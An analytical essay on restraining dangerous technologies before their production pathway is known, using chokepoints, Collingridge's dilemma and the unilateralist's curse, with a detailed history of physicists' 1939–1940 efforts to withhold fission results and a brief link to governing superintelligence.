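# Governing a dangerous technology before anyone knows its production pathway

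## Production pathways, chokepoints and how to judge whether restraint worked

Scientists and governments have several times tried to restrain a dangerous technology before anyone knew how to make it. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep new results on nuclear fission out of the journals, years before anyone could say what an atomic bomb would require. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Biologists faced a variant of the problem in 1974, when some of them published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They already knew how to make it, but not whether the results would be dangerous. People who want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable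 than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, now have to decide what to restrict without knowing how anyone would build it.

A production pathway is all the discoveries, materials, skills and steps used to make a technology, and one technology may have several pathways. A chokepoint is something that every workable pathway needs and that an outsider can watch or deny. A lever is a means of restraint, such as withholding papers, controlling a material, cutting funds or passing a ban. One lever is a publication hold, which is an agreement or rule to delay or withhold scientific results because of the harm they might enable. Another is a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to a stated kind of work, whether voluntary or imposed. A lever applied to a chokepoint stops everyone, while a lever applied to anything else stops only the people who cannot find a way around it.

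### What the atomic bomb required

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) diagrams the bomb's prerequisites as nested boxes. A programme had to complete every box in a vertical stack, but only one of any set placed side by side. Any unbroken line from the top of the diagram to the bottom is one complete pathway. The top level stacks the basic concepts, a major political commitment, and the development of the bomb itself. The basic concepts were fission, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, and the fission chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split nucleus split others. Development could take either of two routes, a uranium bomb or a plutonium bomb, with further alternatives underneath. For example, a reactor for making plutonium needed either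 graphite or heavy water as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons.

A chokepoint must be something that every pathway needs and that an outsider can monitor or deny. Every pathway needed natural uranium, but Ord judges that most of the powers got it fairly easily and that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to keep it from others permanently. Every pathway also depended on the discovery of fission, but the German chemist Otto Hahn published it almost as soon as he had made it, in December 1938, and once physicists everywhere had read about it, nobody could withhold it. Political commitment was just as necessary. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after its government committed fully as in the three years before. But a foreign power can seldom withhold that commitment either.

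After the war, the refined material did serve as a chokepoint. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) writes that fissile material is still the bottleneck and describes the nuclear states' control of it as fairly good. The material can be either enriched uranium or plutonium. Control works because the list is short, inspectors monitor both materials, and producing either one requires a large industrial plant.

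Ord also separates "insight", where a few talented people make sudden progress, from "grind", where money and labour make steady progress. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was largely grind. It employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and spent only about 8% of its budget on scientific work. Outsiders can hope to detect grind but have little hope of detecting an idea. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and similarly finds that effective controls have mostly concentrated on physical assets and that intangible assets are far harder to govern. This makes early restraint harder, because at the start nobody knows which factories to look for. It probably also explains why the first attempts so often target papers and experiments.

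Ord also drew his diagram with some eighty years of hindsight. Nobody isolated plutonium until early 1941, and all five powers began work on reactors before they knew that a reactor would also make material for a bomb. A competent physicist sketching the prerequisites in early 1939 would have left out one of the two main branches. A sketch from 1945 would have had a different fault, because one uranium enrichment method that American, British and Soviet teams had all abandoned during the war later became the most efficient, after small teams got it working.

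### The same problem with letters

Suppose a technology needs A, B and any one of C, D or E. Its three pathways are A-B-C, A-B-D and A-B-E. Controlling A blocks all three, while controlling C and D works only until someone finds E. After that, the restriction mostly burdens people who want C and D for harmless purposes.

Now suppose that a governor without the diagram has watched one team come close to success with A, B and C, and has the means to control one of them. From outside the three look alike, since the team used them all. A governor who picks at random has a one in three chance of picking C, which would only delay production until someone finds D or E. If a second team then appears using A, B and D, the governor learns that C was replaceable. But however many teams use A, there may still be an undiscovered pathway without it. Showing that an ingredient is indispensable requires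 a theory of why nothing else could do its job, and an early governor usually has no such theory.

Controlling C can still help by delaying rivals until they find a substitute, which sometimes takes them a long time. The German wartime programme measured graphite wrongly, discarded it, and so depended on heavy water until the end. Heavy water therefore acted as a chokepoint for that one rival, although a correct diagram would not have marked it as one, and a governor can hardly plan on a rival making such a mistake.

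### Non-proliferation starts from a known diagram

Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, can be planned around known production pathways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, defines an acquisition path in the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* as a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain enough weapons-usable material. Analysts identify the technically plausible paths for each state under comprehensive safeguards, without considering the state's intentions, and use them to set the aims of inspection.

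That analysis draws on a catalogue called the Physical Model. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues) describes it as covering a comprehensive set of technological paths, the materials and equipment each involves, and the signs that would reveal each. In the catalogue's grading, a strong indicator is necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Nobody can grade a sign this way without already knowing what the activity requires. An inspector who knew only A-B-C would grade C as necessary, and would then report that a state using E was clean.

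Nothing guarantees that a dangerous technology will have a chokepoint. The nuclear bomb has one that can be inspected, because it needs materials that are very hard to get, but this was luck. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in the conversation *How civilization could destroy itself*, it might have turned out that anyone could release the same energy with household equipment. Physics rules that out, but nobody had always known this. Bostrom asks how, before anyone had done the physics, "could you have known how it would turn out?" The example is part of his wider argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that there might be a level of technological development at which civilization would almost certainly be devastated. One can doubt that hypothesis and still accept the point about chokepoints.

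### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why early control is hard comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) quotes Collingridge's two starting conditions. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, people could still control the technology but do not know enough about its consequences to justify doing so, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) also quotes a shorter version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

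His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, too much else depended on the car for change to be easy.

Collingridge's remedy was to stop relying on prediction and favour decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect most of the remedy, including his advice to keep several technical options open. Croy thinks the remedy undermines itself. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so policymakers who followed the advice could not know how much to spend on correctability. He concludes that prediction comes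 in degrees and that sensible policy needs some of it. This seems right, and the objection is stronger where a single mistake might be irreversible.

Early control sometimes has a chance of working. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. For hazards that arose in research itself, such as the early recombinant DNA experiments, knowledge was very weak but control was unusually strong, because public agencies funded much of the work and the researchers were a small community who knew one another.

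Collingridge was writing about ignorance of harm, which is different from ignorance of the pathway. A person can have either one without the other. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military use, so in early 1939 he had a fair idea of the danger but very little idea of how anyone would bring it about. The biologists of 1974 were in nearly the opposite position, since they knew how to do their experiments but had little idea of what harm might result.

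| Case | What people knew when restraint was first tried | What nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Fission physics, early 1939 | Neutrons can split uranium nuclei; a chain reaction, and so perhaps a bomb, was conceivable | Whether a bomb was practical, which materials it would need, and that plutonium offered a second route |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | How to join DNA from different organisms | Whether the altered organisms could spread or cause disease |
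| Mirror life, 2024 | Chemists could make some mirror-image molecules; scientists had set out reasons to expect grave harm from a whole organism | How to build a complete mirror organism, and how it would fare outside a laboratory |

When nobody knows a technology's production pathway, it is hard to say which work should stop. This is a separate problem from not knowing the harm, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to stop. The biologists could at least name the experiments that worried them, but Szilard could not have named the critical material and instead asked for silence about results.

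### Compliance, delay and harm

People who call an episode of restraint a success may mean that the people it addressed complied, that it delayed somebody else, or that it reduced harm. One can easily happen without the others. Every member of a moratorium can comply while a laboratory outside it continues at full speed. A publication hold can delay a hostile programme by a year without reducing harm, because it also delays work on defences or because the programme would have failed anyway.

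Compliance is easier to check than delay or harm, because letters, journals and laboratory records show who did what. Assessing delay or harm requires estimating what would have happened if nobody had tried restraint. The delay is the time between when a rival would otherwise have reached some step and when it actually did, and only the actual date is in the historical record.

Simultaneous discovery gives some evidence of how long one scientist's silence would have delayed an idea. Ord notes that only two people are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before news of fission broke. After the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week, so silence from any one of them would have made very little difference. The effect of withholding the discovery of fission itself is harder to judge. Physicists had been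 causing fission since 1934 without recognising it, so if Hahn had kept his discovery secret, he might have delayed it by years. But others may have been close to recognising it by 1938, in which case someone else would have done so by the following spring.

Harm is an even worse measure, because the feared event is usually rare. Suppose a line of research carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade, and a set of rules cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of a safe decade is then 99% without the rules and 99.5% with them, so one safe decade provides almost no evidence about whether the rules worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges this problem in its own favourable cases. Recombinant DNA research went ahead under new safety rules and nothing terrible followed, but one can still read the episode as "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". A sceptic can add that the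 rules may have prevented nothing because the danger never existed.

Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), points out that people underestimate how often restraint has happened because abandoned weapons are less well known than those that were built. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Observers also tend to dismiss such cases afterwards by assuming the technology was never viable. But people can also overcorrect, because some of the delays on Maas's list, though real, are weak evidence of what deliberate intervention can achieve. The list includes mechanised sawmills, which nobody in England pursued for centuries because of a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them, and programmes that ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting.

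### How far the nuclear case can carry

Writers on AI draw on the bomb more than on any other precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history, from the first years after the discovery of fission to the regulation of power stations. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the work, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of the literature does not depend on the two technologies being similar. Scholars borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, learn which arrangements are likely to fail, and use the bold schemes of the 1940s to get ambitious proposals a hearing. She also notes that the scholars themselves admit that there is only one nuclear history, that its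 records may be biased, and that it offers no direct counterfactuals.

The long success of nuclear inspection is weak evidence about restraining a technology whose production pathway is still unknown, because it came after scientists had worked out the pathway and depended on a physical bottleneck that happened to exist. The years from 1939 to 1941 are a closer match, and the biological cases help because they involved other kinds of ignorance.

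Vermeer thinks a nuclear style of governance may suit AI if dangerous systems need large resources and physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If they are dangerous but widely accessible, he thinks something closer to the governance of genetic engineering may suit it. Which case applies depends on production pathways that nobody has yet mapped, but many current proposals assume the first and treat computing power as the chokepoint.

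## Physicists' agreements to withhold fission results, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard first tried to restrict knowledge of the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission. He realized that if an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He did not know which element would do this, or whether any would, but he applied for a British patent and asked the authorities to keep it secret. Adams, in *Anniversary*, dates the first application to 12 March 1934, while the historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, starts from the late June filing that became the core of the final text. The Patent Office accepted the patent in 1936 but did not publish it until 1949.

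Inventors normally get a patent in exchange for publishing, and historians give different reasons why Szilard used one to keep a secret. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), treats the patent as the only way a scientist then had to control what others did with his work. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, add that Szilard assigned it to the British Admiralty so that nobody could publish the idea and turn it into a weapon. Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard mainly wanted official attention, because technical and security staff would see a secret military patent and might then fund the research. Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists his purpose as unclear. He may well have wanted both secrecy and attention. He wanted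 the research to continue, with some governments pursuing it and others not hearing of it, and his later schemes had the same aim.

In 1935 Leo Szilard wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, suggesting that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to show dangerous results only to one another. He did not expect much, because many people, he wrote, would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". David Collingridge described the same dilemma in 1980.

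The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's proposal. They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted money from his patents, and disliked secrecy on principle. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent of them, had already rejected an earlier version of the idea so firmly that Szilard told a friend he had been thrown out of Rutherford's office.

Wellerstein argues that Szilard's doubters were right on the evidence of the time. The patent assumed a nuclear reaction that no experiment had shown. Much of it relied on hypothetical particles of two or four neutrons stuck together, and some of the reactions Szilard wrote out would have absorbed energy. The claim closest to the truth concerned chains of ordinary neutrons and named uranium and thorium, but he dropped it from the final text. With funding, he would have fired neutrons at one element after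 another, starting far from uranium. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford himself had suggested clusters of neutrons in 1920, so the speculation was less odd then than it looks now. Wellerstein accepted this but still thought it odd to patent processes that depended on undiscovered particles.

A government that had believed Szilard in 1935 and tried to control the materials in his patent would have monitored beryllium. By the end of 1938, Szilard himself had nearly given up. In late December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because indium, another of his candidates, had failed too. A month later, after hearing about fission, he cabled London to ignore the letter.

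### The attempt of spring 1939

By then it was too late to keep fission itself secret. On 27 January 1939 John Dunning, whose group at Columbia University had just confirmed fission, wrote in his notebook that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy might mean internationally. But as Badash and colleagues point out, Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had announced the discovery at a Washington conference the day before. The Washington *Evening Star* put the story on its front page on 28 January, and within two weeks a popular science magazine was discussing explosions.

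Physicists could still withhold the next result, the number of new neutrons each fission released. A chain reaction was possible only if there were enough of them. Nobody had measured the number yet, and Szilard wanted whoever did to keep it secret. Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia and was its leading nuclear physicist, answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

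As Szilard remembered it, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction until someone had shown it was real, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Fermi's rule is good for deciding what to believe but worse for deciding what to publish, because nobody can take a publication back.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who then signed himself Joliot. They knew each other slightly, since Joliot (1937) had offered him the use of a high-voltage machine in Paris. Szilard had heard of a telegram from Paris with the words "Joliot's experiments secret", and concluded that the French were working on fission and keeping it quiet, as scientists ordinarily do until they are ready to claim a result. Weart sees some misunderstanding here, because Joliot began his fission experiments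 only in late January, after the telegram's addressee had left Paris. It is not clear what the telegram was about. By the time Szilard wrote, though, his guess about the experiments was correct.

Szilard explained in the letter that fission might release neutrons, that this might allow a chain reaction, and that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He asked Joliot for nothing definite. Physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back papers, he wrote, and he would cable if they decided to. He called the letter "merely a precaution". Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy.

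The French team had a letter from Szilard, who had no job and might or might not be in touch again, and another from a Nobel laureate who was evidently a competitor. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea and "simply published".

Their paper in *Nature* reported that fission does release neutrons. Weart dates it to 16 March, but the issue is dated 18 March. The later date must be right, because *Nature* was a weekly and printed the second French paper on 22 April, exactly five weeks after 18 March. An American news agency put out a story about the first paper on 16 March, which may explain the error.

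Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had meanwhile found the same thing. On 15 March, as they finished writing, German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. The groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day anyway. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority, which was against him. He arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely. On either dating, the French paper was already in print when this first American agreement to withhold the result began.

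When Fermi learned of the French paper, he thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans withheld their results, Joliot would have to agree to do the same, since otherwise they would see his work without his seeing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who was slow to make it.

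Szilard and his friends used the delay to build a wider agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban's, cabled definite terms to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that the dates would establish priority, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. In the meantime laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Weisskopf also cabled the physicist Patrick Blackett in England, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac, asking him to support Blackett. Wigner called the matter urgent because the Americans knew they would lose out if scientists elsewhere published and they did not.

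Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, answered for Denmark. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he agreed anyway. He drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing, though he apparently did not post it at once.

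In the United States, Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois promised to hold back future papers. Perhaps the most useful recruit was John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put any newcomer to the subject in touch with the physicists withholding results.

### Why Joliot refused

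Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work.

This objection rested on a mistake for which Science Service was partly responsible. Roberts had seen a small number of neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French had detected the neutrons that fission releases immediately. When Science Service reported the French paper in March, it wrongly said the result confirmed what Roberts had already announced. Weart thinks the French had very likely seen this report. If so, they had read that the Americans had beaten them and were telling the newspapers. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's paper was harmless and that Roberts's group had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had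 studied the question and thought it best to publish now.

In the official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Smyth offered little explanation beyond this mistake. He wrote that Joliot refused, apparently because of one letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He presumably meant Roberts's paper, although in their cable the French complained about the press and did not mention the journal. Smyth also counted Fermi among the physicists who pressed for restriction, which is hard to reconcile with Fermi's "Nuts!" The reasons the French themselves gave cast doubt on Smyth's implication that somewhat better coordination in February might have saved the scheme.

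In a letter to Szilard of 19 April, Joliot wrote that he was certainly one of the first to understand the case for delay. He said his only reasons against it were that other laboratories were also at work and that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what fission might mean for energy. He accepted the principle of an agreement, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

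Looking back years later, the French team recalled a longer list:

- They thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and that industrial nuclear power would come much sooner. They were right about the only kind of bomb that physicists had then considered, which would have used tons of natural uranium.
- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
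- If they kept quiet and others did not, others would get the credit. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent. As far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were promoting it, and they would have found it more plausible coming from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.
- Losing priority might also cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
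- Even if every laboratory joined, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely knew about chain reactions already.

Joliot's letter has the advantage of dating from the time, but he was writing to a colleague he had just turned down and had good reason not to mention credit or money. The later recollections are less flattering, so they are probably closer to the truth. A better proposal could have answered some of these objections. Weisskopf's cable already offered dated manuscripts as protection for priority, and Szilard could have asked Bohr to sign it.

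The worry about people outside the agreement was harder to address. In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a review calculating that a large enough mass of uranium could release its energy in an exceedingly violent explosion. Weart writes that Szilard's effort came within an inch of success, which is fair if success means getting the leading laboratories in four friendly countries to agree to keep quiet. It is much less clear that their silence would have kept the idea from anyone else.

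Pegram, who did not know how many people Szilard had recruited, decided that secrecy was hopeless, partly because Goldhaber, in Illinois, already knew the Columbia results. Szilard had told Goldhaber the results and pledged him to secrecy, but Rabi thought Goldhaber's knowing them proved that the news was out. Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, the figure Szilard had most wanted to withhold.

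### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general problem of which this looks like an example. Suppose that several agents can each take some step alone, such as publishing a result, and that each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the step's true value, and each agent's estimate is that value plus a random error. If the step is harmful, everyone should hold back, but an agent who overestimates its value by enough will think it worthwhile and take it.

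Let *p* be the probability that any one agent makes this mistake, and suppose that the *n* agents decide independently. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five research groups each independently have a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. With ten groups, it is about 89%. To reduce the overall risk for five groups to 20%, each group would have to cut its chance of publishing to about 4%.

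In the model, every member is unselfish and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the most optimistic member still decides for everyone. Conversely, when a project needs everyone's cooperation, the most pessimistic member can spoil it. Joliot's refusal fits both descriptions, because he went ahead with publishing, which spoiled the joint effort to withhold results.

The groups did not decide independently, which could make publication either less or more likely than the formula gives. The physicists shared evidence, friends and newspapers, and most of them had the same grounds for thinking a bomb remote. Such correlated judgements lower the chance that at least one group publishes. If all five groups always reached the same decision, that chance would be 20%, the same as for a single group. But the groups were also rivals, and each had more reason to publish if it expected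 the others to do so. Fermi's letter to Joliot can only have strengthened that expectation. If fear of losing the race raises each group's chance from 20% to 40%, and their decisions are otherwise independent, the chance that somebody publishes rises to 92%. Nobody can estimate the real probabilities for 1939, so we can't know which effect was larger.

Publication by one group also changed what the others did next. Fermi gave up on secrecy as soon as he heard about the French paper, and Pegram allowed the Columbia papers to be published after Joliot refused. A single publication can therefore end the whole agreement, including its protection of unpublished results, though these reactions do not affect the chance that at least one group publishes.

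The model also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, but the French were partly worried about credit and funding. The remedy therefore differs, because a scientist who misjudges a danger needs to hear what other people think, while one who fears losing a grant needs assurance about it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence and arguments. If that is impractical, each can consider what being the only one in favour would imply, and require a more favourable estimate before acting. In a worked example where a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, the best threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two agents and to 1 with four. They can also defer to the group, roughly as Fermi did in March 1939 when he accepted the majority's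 decision even though he thought secrecy was wrong.

Each of these remedies would have been difficult in 1939. Pooling arguments about a dangerous idea spreads the idea. Szilard's letter explained the chain reaction and the bomb to a laboratory that, for all he knew, had thought of neither. He also could not write to people he did not know about. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons, and at first vowed to tell nobody. Weisskopf's list of cooperating countries omitted Poland.

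Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse. He changed his mind when war broke out and confided in colleagues, which they say triggered Britain's bomb project. That claim seems too strong, because George Thomson had already decided to warn the British government in the spring of 1939, after reading the second French paper.

The result of deferring to the group depends on which group is meant. Joliot was the only physicist Szilard had approached who refused to go along, so if he had deferred to the others, he would have kept quiet. But Szilard was himself in the minority in thinking that a bomb was a serious prospect. Fermi, Bohr and the French all disagreed with him, and most physicists in March 1939 probably would have too.

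### The papers of 1940

In July 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that when they did it might be possible to establish "a sort of second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while physicists in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. In April 1940, Szilard drafted further letters asking whether Joliot had changed his policy.

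Szilard also sought help from the American government. He hoped that the small uranium committee President Roosevelt had set up under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, would take charge of secrecy. He suggested to Briggs that a special fund supplement the salaries of physicists who had not yet made a name, in return for their not publishing. He thought it unfair to ask this of them for nothing, since they were giving up more than established scientists were. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia. The committee did not act on the suggestion. At a meeting in late April, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might get together and censor themselves.

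They were already doing so, one paper at a time.

| Paper, 1940 | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard, February | Calculations indicating a strong possibility of making a reactor work | He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked for an indefinite delay |
| Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis, April | Neutron absorption in uranium | Szilard persuaded him to hold it back when it was already in proof |
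| Anderson and Fermi, spring | A measurement that favoured carbon as a moderator | Fermi wanted to publish; Pegram asked him not to |
| Louis Turner, May | A prediction that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium | Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay it after hearing from Szilard |
| Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, June | The discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium | The *Physical Review* published it on 15 June |

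Szilard withheld his own paper as an example to others, but he also used it to put pressure on the government. Albert Einstein warned in a letter passed to the White House that the paper would be published unless somebody held it up. Szilard also bluffed a little in his reply to Turner, saying that his paper was secret, which implied an official effort to withhold papers before there was one. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the carbon measurement secret, and gave way only when Pegram, who had thought secrecy hopeless a year earlier, took Szilard's side. Whether withholding these results slowed the German programme is a separate question.

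McMillan and Abelson's paper, which was published despite the hold, shows how hard it is to withhold the right research without knowing the production pathway. They were studying elements heavier than uranium at Berkeley and saw no connection with the fission problem. An understanding not to publish on fission would not obviously have covered their work. Readers could see why it mattered only if they knew Turner's idea, which was in a paper that Szilard had persuaded people to withhold. The physicists who understood the danger could have warned Berkeley only by telling more people about it. Scientists from as far away as Britain protested when McMillan and Abelson's paper appeared, and the protests helped to settle the argument in favour of secrecy.

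### Review through the journals

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, supplied the organisation that Szilard had lacked. He had discussed the problem at length with Szilard and Wigner, and had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. According to Smyth, he proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the Academy's research council in April 1940. In a telephone interview (Weart, *Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled that some of those present were sceptical. He said he took charge of a subcommittee that was nominally about isotopes, because he did not want to mention uranium, and left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

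Around the beginning of June, Breit started writing to journal editors. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent him a copy, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. Breit mailed it to the members of his subcommittee, who included Briggs, Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and told the editor what they had decided. Harmless papers could be published, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of people working on the subject, so that research could continue. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

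The editors agreed, and according to Weart, the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks. AIP's catalogue of the *Physical Review records, 1940-1947* lists Szilard among those who corresponded with Breit and Tate about the restrictions, so he seems to have taken part from outside the committee. Smyth called the arrangement very successful and stressed that it was purely voluntary. He added that most American physicists soon moved into war work, after which hardly any papers reached the committee. Its record is therefore good evidence about the first months, but weak evidence about how long scientists would have kept complying with only a promise of later credit.

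The most obvious change since 1939 was the war. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army when Breit's letters went out. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The promise to protect priority can explain less of the difference, because Weisskopf had offered the French something similar in 1939 and they refused.

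The war had also stopped British, French and German scientists from publishing, so an American who held back a paper ran less risk of losing the credit to one of them. The scheme no longer needed the consent of Joliot or any foreign laboratory. The request also now came from a member of the National Academy acting through one of its committees, whereas the French later recalled doubting the 1939 pact partly because only two refugees seemed to be behind it.

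Breit also changed who decided whether a paper was published. Under the 1939 proposal, each laboratory decided for itself whether to withhold its results, and any one of them could end the agreement by publishing. Under his scheme, a paper also had to get past an editor and, in doubtful cases, reviewers who knew the subject. Suppose again that each of five groups has a 20% chance of submitting a dangerous paper, and that editors and reviewers stop nine in ten of these papers. The chance that at least one appears falls from 67% to about 10%. The journals were therefore a chokepoint for open publication in America, but only for papers that an editor could recognise as dangerous.

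In early 1939 Szilard could ask only for silence about neutrons. By the summer of 1940 the physicists in Breit's circle could more easily recognise which results to withhold, because they knew that a good moderator mattered and that a reactor might make a second bomb material. It is hard to say how much this contributed to their agreement to withhold results, because France fell in the same few months, and Lawrence gave the war as his reason.

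Weart's description of the scheme as the work of physicists alone, with no government participation, is nearly right. No official ordered it and no law required it, but Briggs, who sat on Breit's subcommittee, was a government official and chaired the President's uranium committee. The physicists' work became harder to separate from the government's in June 1940, when Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and Breit, Pegram and Urey joined Briggs on the uranium committee.

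In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein describes a gradual shift between 1939 and 1943. Individuals first censored themselves, then journals did it for them, then the civilian government imposed secrecy, and finally the military did so once the Army had taken over the bomb project. He considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution in this period, ahead of the patent and the letter that Einstein signed, because it led to lasting institutions. The scientists who built the early stages expected them to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

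## Whether withholding the fission results slowed rival bomb programmes

The best evidence of what withholding publication might have prevented comes from the French neutron estimate of 22 April 1939, which nobody managed to withhold. Weart writes that it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted George Thomson to warn the British government and start experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov, who later ran the Soviet bomb programme, and others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium at around this time, though Weart says only that the French work may have prompted them.

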